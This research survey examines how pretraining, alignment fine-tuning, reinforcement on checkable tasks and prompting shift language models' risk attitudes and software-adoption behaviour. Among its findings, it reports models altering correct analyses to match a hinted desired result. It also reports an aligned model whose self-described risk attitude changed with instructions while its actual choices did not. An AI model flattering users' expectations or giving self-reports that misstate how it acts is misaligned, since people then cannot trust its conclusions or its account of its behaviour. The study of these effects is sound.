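Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage could change how an AI agent weighs cost, reputation and uncertainty. The model first learns from large amounts of text. Alignment training, often based on human ratings, then teaches it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many recent models also train on tasks whose answers a program can check. Whoever uses the model then adds instructions. The clearest experiment on any of these stages found that alignment training made a small model much more cautious with gambles. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that aligned models adopt new things more readily than people.

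### Learning from text

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it should reproduce the attitudes that people express in writing. It should share people's concern for reputation and their dislike of losses and unknown odds, since they write a great deal about all of these. It is more likely to differ from people in how it weighs costs. Advertisements and reviews describe a product's features at length, but few people write about the hours they spent moving old records into it.

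Most recent models give losses much less weight than people do, so training on human text alone can't explain their behaviour unless people write about losses differently from how they choose. Tests of base models could show whether the text is responsible. But base models are awkward to test because they continue a text instead of answering a question, so they may respond to a survey question by writing another one.

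*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares base models with two kinds of aligned model: instruction-tuned models, which are trained on examples of requests and good answers, and models trained further on human ratings. Standard utility formulas described the instruction-tuned models best. The base models and the models trained on ratings often chose in more complicated or inconsistent ways. Alignment training therefore seems to change how orderly a model's choices are as well as how cautious they are. This complicates any comparison, because an erratic model will sometimes pick the risky option by accident and seem more willing to take risks than it is.

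*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The average payoff is infinite, yet most people would pay only a small sum to play. The study treats any difference as a change in behaviour, not as evidence of internal change. This caution is sensible because the game is famous, and an instruction-tuned model may offer a small sum only because it has learned that this is the usual answer.

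### What 178 examples did to a small model

A model trained on human ratings learns to give the kind of answer raters like. Raters can see whether an answer sounds careful, but a rater who reads a hotel recommendation doesn't pay for the room, and never learns whether a recommended software switch failed. Training on ratings should therefore favour answers that sound careful while teaching the model little about costs that appear later. Its effect on how the model weighs reputational risk is harder to predict. A model trained not to embarrass its developer might also protect its principal's reputation, or it might protect only its developer's.

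Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested how alignment affects caution by fine-tuning copies of one model on different examples. The model was a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. The examples came from a public set of questions with good and bad answers, with 58 about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the good answer declines to help. The researchers trained a separate copy on each topic and a fourth on all 178 examples.

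The researchers then asked each copy 180 times whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and 100 times how much of $10 it would stake on a gamble. The model also read transcripts of calls in which large American companies discussed their results with investors, and judged how each company planned to change its capital spending, on a scale from −1 (a substantial decrease) to +1 (a substantial increase). The average of these judgments is the investment score.

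| Training | Calls itself risk-averse | Stakes, out of $10 | Investment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15% | $6.98 | 0.124 |
| Harmless | 0% | $5.00 | 0.050 |
| Helpful | 1% | $4.98 | 0.043 |
| Honest | 33% | $4.62 | 0.009 |
| All three | 98% | $1.82 | 0.001 |

The original model called itself risk-loving in 81% of its answers. After training on all three topics, it called itself risk-averse in 98% and staked about a quarter as much. The trained model differs from the original only in this added training, so the training must have caused the change. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence of training's effect than a comparison between models from different companies.

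The gamble had a 50% chance of doubling the stake and a 50% chance of losing it, so it gained nothing on average, and anyone with even a slight dislike of risk should have staked nothing. The change in the stakes therefore doesn't show that the model became too cautious. In a more realistic task, each version of the model divided money between an American share index and government bonds. When given average returns from recessions, the original model put 43% into shares and the fully aligned one put in 4%. When given returns from other periods, they put in 54% and 35%. The aligned model was more cautious in both cases, but it also responded much more to bad conditions, as a careful investor should.

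The investment score is weaker evidence of caution than it looks. The model was forecasting other people's spending, so a low score doesn't mean it would have advised against spending. An answer that the transcript contained no relevant information also counted as zero. The fully aligned model gave at least half of the 9,348 transcripts a score of almost exactly zero, whereas a model that had become pessimistic should have predicted cuts, with scores well below zero. The aligned model seems to have stopped drawing conclusions from the transcripts, perhaps because its training had rewarded it for avoiding overconfident answers.

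### The newer version of the experiment

The latest version of *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025) starts from a different version of Mistral 7B and uses a better gamble. The model has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times its stake and a 67% chance of losing the stake. Each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67), so betting less now lowers the model's expected winnings. The stake still fell from $5.65 out of $10 to $1.05 after training on all three topics. When the model had $100, the stake fell from $58.75 to nothing.

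The results for single topics are less consistent. Every answer from the copy trained only on helpfulness described it as risk-averse, yet it invested more in a share index than the original model (6.9 versus 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 10). The copy trained only on honesty also invested slightly more. Only the copy trained on all three topics was more cautious than the original in every task. In the 2024 version, answers from the copies trained on harmlessness and helpfulness almost always described them as risk-neutral, so a model's description of its own risk attitude depends heavily on the starting model or the wording of the question.

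Ouyang and colleagues also repeated the full training on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small Llama and Qwen models. Across the five models, they estimate that a 10% increase in ethics scores reduces the appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. Each regression uses more than 2,000 answers, but only five models were trained, and Mistral changed the most, so the estimate is less certain than the number of answers suggests. GPT-4o barely changed. It already gave the good answer to more than 90% of the ethics questions, and the extra training didn't raise its score.

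Even so, GPT-4o's investment score also fell to near zero after the extra training. Better ethics can't explain this, because its ethics score hadn't improved. The training may have just taught the models to give brief, noncommittal answers. It also seems to have done wider damage in Mistral, whose score fell from 33% to 10% on a set of riddles and from 70% to 17% on questions about sentiment. Training a copy on 178 neutral examples, such as questions about geography, would help show how much of the caution came from the ethical content and how much from the retraining itself.

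Ouyang and colleagues suggest that alignment training may favour safe actions through its reward function, the formula that scores a model's answers during training. But they fine-tuned the model to imitate good answers, without using a reward function. A simpler explanation is that the good answers share a careful tone, which the model carried over to questions about money. Some of the harmlessness examples mention risk, but the helpfulness and honesty examples don't, so the word "risk" can't be the whole cause.

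The Mistral model in the newer version had already learned to follow instructions, and the other four had gone through their developers' alignment training, so none was truly a base model. The experiment therefore shows what additional alignment does to small or old models. Across the 50 models that Ouyang and colleagues surveyed, those with higher safety rankings tended to be more cautious, but the ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in two of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a carefully aligned model, staked $9.56 out of $10, more than any other model in the survey.

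### Do human raters average out a model's attitudes?

Sun and colleagues found a narrow range of risk attitudes among six models. They suggest this is because alignment training averages over the feedback of many people, which leaves models with a consensus attitude. Their July 2026 study didn't test this explanation. It compared finished models with people, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether an attitude comes from the training text, the model's architecture or the human feedback.

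The models surveyed by Ouyang and colleagues differed more on one task than averaging, taken literally, would predict. If every company hired 1,000 raters from the same population, the groups' average attitudes would vary only about 3% as much as individuals' attitudes (1/√1000), so the models should be almost identical. But on the favourable gamble, Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked nearly everything, GPT-4o staked $3.39 and Google's Gemma 2 9B staked nothing. All three put close to 7 out of 10 into the share index, so whether models seem alike depends a lot on the task. Financial advisers commonly recommend a mix of shares and bonds, and the models may have learned the same advice.

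Raters also judge an assistant's answers rather than choosing gambles for themselves. Someone who loves risk may still want an assistant to recommend a diversified fund. If training reflects what people like to hear from an assistant, it could make models more cautious than the raters.

Training on ratings can also exaggerate a majority instead of averaging. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Suppose that a share q of raters prefers a cautious answer to a bold one. If the model fits the ratings perfectly, then

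new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[q / (1 − q)] / β

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the cautious answer's probability to the bold one's, and β (beta) controls how close the model stays to its earlier behaviour. If the model gave each answer half the time before training, 60% of raters prefer the cautious one and β is 0.1, the new log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 0.1, or about 4.05. The model then gives the cautious answer 98% of the time. With a β of 1, it would do so 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer that answer.

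This process would make each model very consistent, but models from different companies could still disagree, because a small change in the majority can reverse the result. This explanation fits the evidence better than averaging does. Researchers could test the two explanations by measuring several companies' models before and after alignment. Alignment should bring the companies' models closer together if it averages, but could also push them apart if it exaggerates majorities.

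### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a developer can reward a model whenever a program confirms that its answer is correct. The scoring determines what this teaches the model about uncertainty. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns the same as no answer, the model should always guess, even with a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

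Under either rule, the model learns to maximise its average score. It should therefore treat gains and losses alike and consider risk only when it lowers the average. It should count costs and reputational damage when they affect the score and ignore them otherwise. If a programming task is scored only on whether the code works, for instance, the model has no incentive to write code that colleagues can understand quickly.

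Reasoning models, which usually receive a lot of this training, partly fit these predictions. Some took more risk than GPT-4o in the lottery studies. Another hint comes from the survey by Ouyang and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o1-preview staked $4.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $4.85. Stakes could range only from zero to $10, so a standard deviation that large means it staked almost everything or almost nothing in nearly every run. GPT-4o had a similar average but a standard deviation of only $0.99.

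A model that maximises the average payoff could choose either extreme, depending on how it reads the question. If winning two and a half times the stake means a profit of that size, each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average and the model should stake everything. If it means receiving that amount in total, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average and the model should stake nothing. A moderate stake is safer for someone who isn't sure which reading is right. If this explanation is correct, o1-preview gave little weight to the chance that it had misread the question.

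*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports preliminary signs that reasoning models are volatile on a standard questionnaire about risk. The models sometimes gave a separate recommendation for each scenario, or kept reasoning without reaching an answer. Separate recommendations could serve a firm well, since the right software may depend on facts that the agent doesn't have. But all of these are observations of finished models, so they can't separate the effect of training on checkable tasks from the effect of other training.

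### Can an instruction undo the training?

Instructions are the last influence on an agent and the only one that most principals control. The hotel and foraging experiments suggest that a sentence about a budget or risk tolerance can outweigh a model's default attitude. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether such instructions can also outweigh alignment training. They told each copy of Mistral that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent and offered it the favourable gamble again. The table shows the average stake out of $10.

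| Training | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-neutral | Told to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | $8.76 | $7.16 | $1.78 |
| Harmless | $9.00 | $4.39 | $0.10 |
| Helpful | $8.62 | $6.85 | $3.92 |
| Honest | $4.01 | $4.10 | $4.33 |
| All three | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a lasting caution that instructions can't easily override. This is true of the copy trained on all three topics, but the copies trained only on harmlessness or helpfulness followed the instructions closely. The copy trained only on honesty ignored them here but followed them when choosing between shares and bonds.

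The row of zeros may reflect a fixed reply that the model learned for this kind of question, rather than an attitude to risk. The fully aligned copy gave the same answer in all 300 runs. In another task, it chose the second safest of six options every time, whatever the instruction. Even a very cautious decision maker should respond a little when told to love risk. Yet when the same copy was asked to rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, its rating was 6.2 when told to be risk-loving and 4.1 when told to be risk-averse. A principal who tested the instruction by asking the agent about its attitude would have thought that the instruction had worked.

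### Training an attitude on purpose

If training can change risk attitudes by accident, it should also be able to set them deliberately. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried to make two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, choose as particular people would. They first gave the models descriptions of 400 invented people. Llama classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. When it made choices for these people in a series of gambles, the difference disappeared, and it gave losses only about half the weight of equal gains for both men and women.

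Liu and colleagues then used DPO to connect the descriptions with the choices. For each person labelled risk-seeking, the preferred text was a statement such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and the rejected text was a more cautious one. For people labelled risk-averse, the preferences were reversed. The published version of *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* reports that this training improved how the models handled losses. Training on statements about risk can therefore change choices between gambles, which makes it more plausible that Mistral's ethics training also changed such choices.

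The method has a serious flaw for practical use because its labels are a model's guesses about the invented people. A model that labels nearly all women risk-averse will learn to choose cautiously for nearly all women. Labels based on people's actual choices would avoid this problem.

Training can also change newer and larger models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models with up to 31 billion parameters on constitutions, which are written descriptions of the character a model should have. A constitution that favoured risk lowered one model's score on a test of risk-averse attitudes from 0.53 to 0.19 and raised its score on a test of risk-seeking attitudes from 0.51 to 0.80. Simpler training methods had much less effect on attitudes. Some of them also taught the Gemma models to start long calculations when asked unrelated questions about the dangers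 of advanced AI, and the models often ran out of space before choosing an answer.

These constitutions address risk directly, so the results don't show whether training for harmlessness would make current models more cautious as a side effect. Given these results, though, a developer who noticed such a side effect could try to correct it.

Buchanan and Foster also set a target risk attitude by fine-tuning. Without it, all twelve models they tested were risk-averse in a portfolio task, though to different degrees. But the models' preferences changed with the wording of the prompt, so a firm that trained its agent on portfolios couldn't be sure that the attitude would carry over to software. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports, however, that the attitudes it trained with DPO carried over to questions unlike those used in training.

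The same approach could in principle teach an agent to count costs. A firm could collect pairs of software recommendations in which the better one accounts for the work the software would create for other departments. The firm would have to vary which program the better recommendation favors, or the agent might learn to reject new software rather than to count its costs.

### Why would a cautious model adopt readily?

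Ouyang and colleagues found that alignment training made models more cautious with gambles than they had been before, yet the aligned models in Feng and colleagues' experiments tended to have lower adoption thresholds than people. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can become more cautious through training and still be bolder than people.

But this can't be the full explanation, because GPT-3.5 seems cautious in one setting and willing to take up new things in the other. In the survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 79% of the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers described it as risk-averse, and it staked only $3.86 on the favourable gamble. Yet agents run on GPT-3.5 adopted policies and apps more readily than people did. The two studies may have used different versions of the model.

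One possible reason is that the adoption tasks mentioned no losses. A person who reads about a new messaging app may remember an earlier one that lost her photos, while an agent may consider only the dangers in the description. In the earlier example, a person has a resistance of 1.2 and a social weight of 2, so her threshold is 0.6. If half of her resistance comes from failures she imagines, an agent that imagines none has a resistance of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3. If the description then mentions the possible failure and the agent weighs it one and a half times as heavily as she does, its resistance rises to 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and its threshold to 0.75. The same agent would then be readier to adopt than she is when the description omits the failure, and more reluctant when it mentions it.

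A cautious agent may also treat popularity as a sign of safety. If most of a person's friends use an app, it probably works. Alignment training would then increase the weight of the social signal instead of reducing resistance. This fits the finding that agents generally gave more relative weight to what friends do. If this explanation is right, an agent should also be more reluctant than people to adopt something that nobody else has.

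Alignment training may also favour saying yes, because raters tend to like helpful answers and choosing "none" from a list of products can look unhelpful. Allen and Peterson (2026) report a related result in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, in which 14 models analysed simulated data on hospital mergers and prices. The models most likely to reach the correct conclusion from a neutral prompt were often the most likely to change it when the prompt hinted at a desired result. Allen and Peterson suggest that training on ratings may reward such changes, because raters sometimes prefer answers that match their expectations. They also note that a model may have learned motivated reasoning from human text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

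If adoption works the same way, an agent whose manager sounds excited about new software might lower its estimate of the costs without changing the weight it gives them. But nothing in the adoption surveys indicated which answer anyone wanted, so this explanation works only if the agents took a list of new products as a hint to choose one.

Research on omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, suggests the opposite. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models showed a stronger omission bias than people. A model that generally prefers inaction would likely keep its current software. However, the earlier work used only 13 pairs of moral scenarios and few model families, and the bias may not apply to choosing an app, which harms nobody. Testing a base model and its aligned version on the same scenarios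 could show whether alignment training strengthens the preference for inaction. Running the fruit-voting test on both could show whether the training strengthens deference to a majority.

The three explanations predict different reactions to small changes in an adoption task:

| Change to the task | Agent overlooks losses nobody mentions | Agent treats popularity as safety | Agent tends to say yes |
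|---|---|---|---|
| No peers have adopted | More willing than people | Less willing than people | More willing than people |
| The description adds a 10% chance of failure | Becomes much less willing | Relies more on peers | Changes little |
| Peers received the product at random | Changes little | Responds less to peers | Changes little |
| The question is whether to keep the current product | Changes little | Changes little | Favours keeping it |

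The product should be something like accounting software rather than a messaging app, which becomes more useful when friends have it, even if they got it at random. Feng and colleagues' existing data could help with the first row, since some of their policies had the support of only 1% of friends.

Researchers could also give the adoption tasks to Mistral copies like those of Ouyang and colleagues. This would take few resources because the training needs only 178 examples. If agents tend to say yes, the copy trained on helpfulness should choose "none" least often. If they treat popularity as a sign of safety, the copy trained on all three topics should give the most weight to peers. If they overlook losses that nobody mentions, the copies should adopt at similar rates until the description mentions something that could go wrong.
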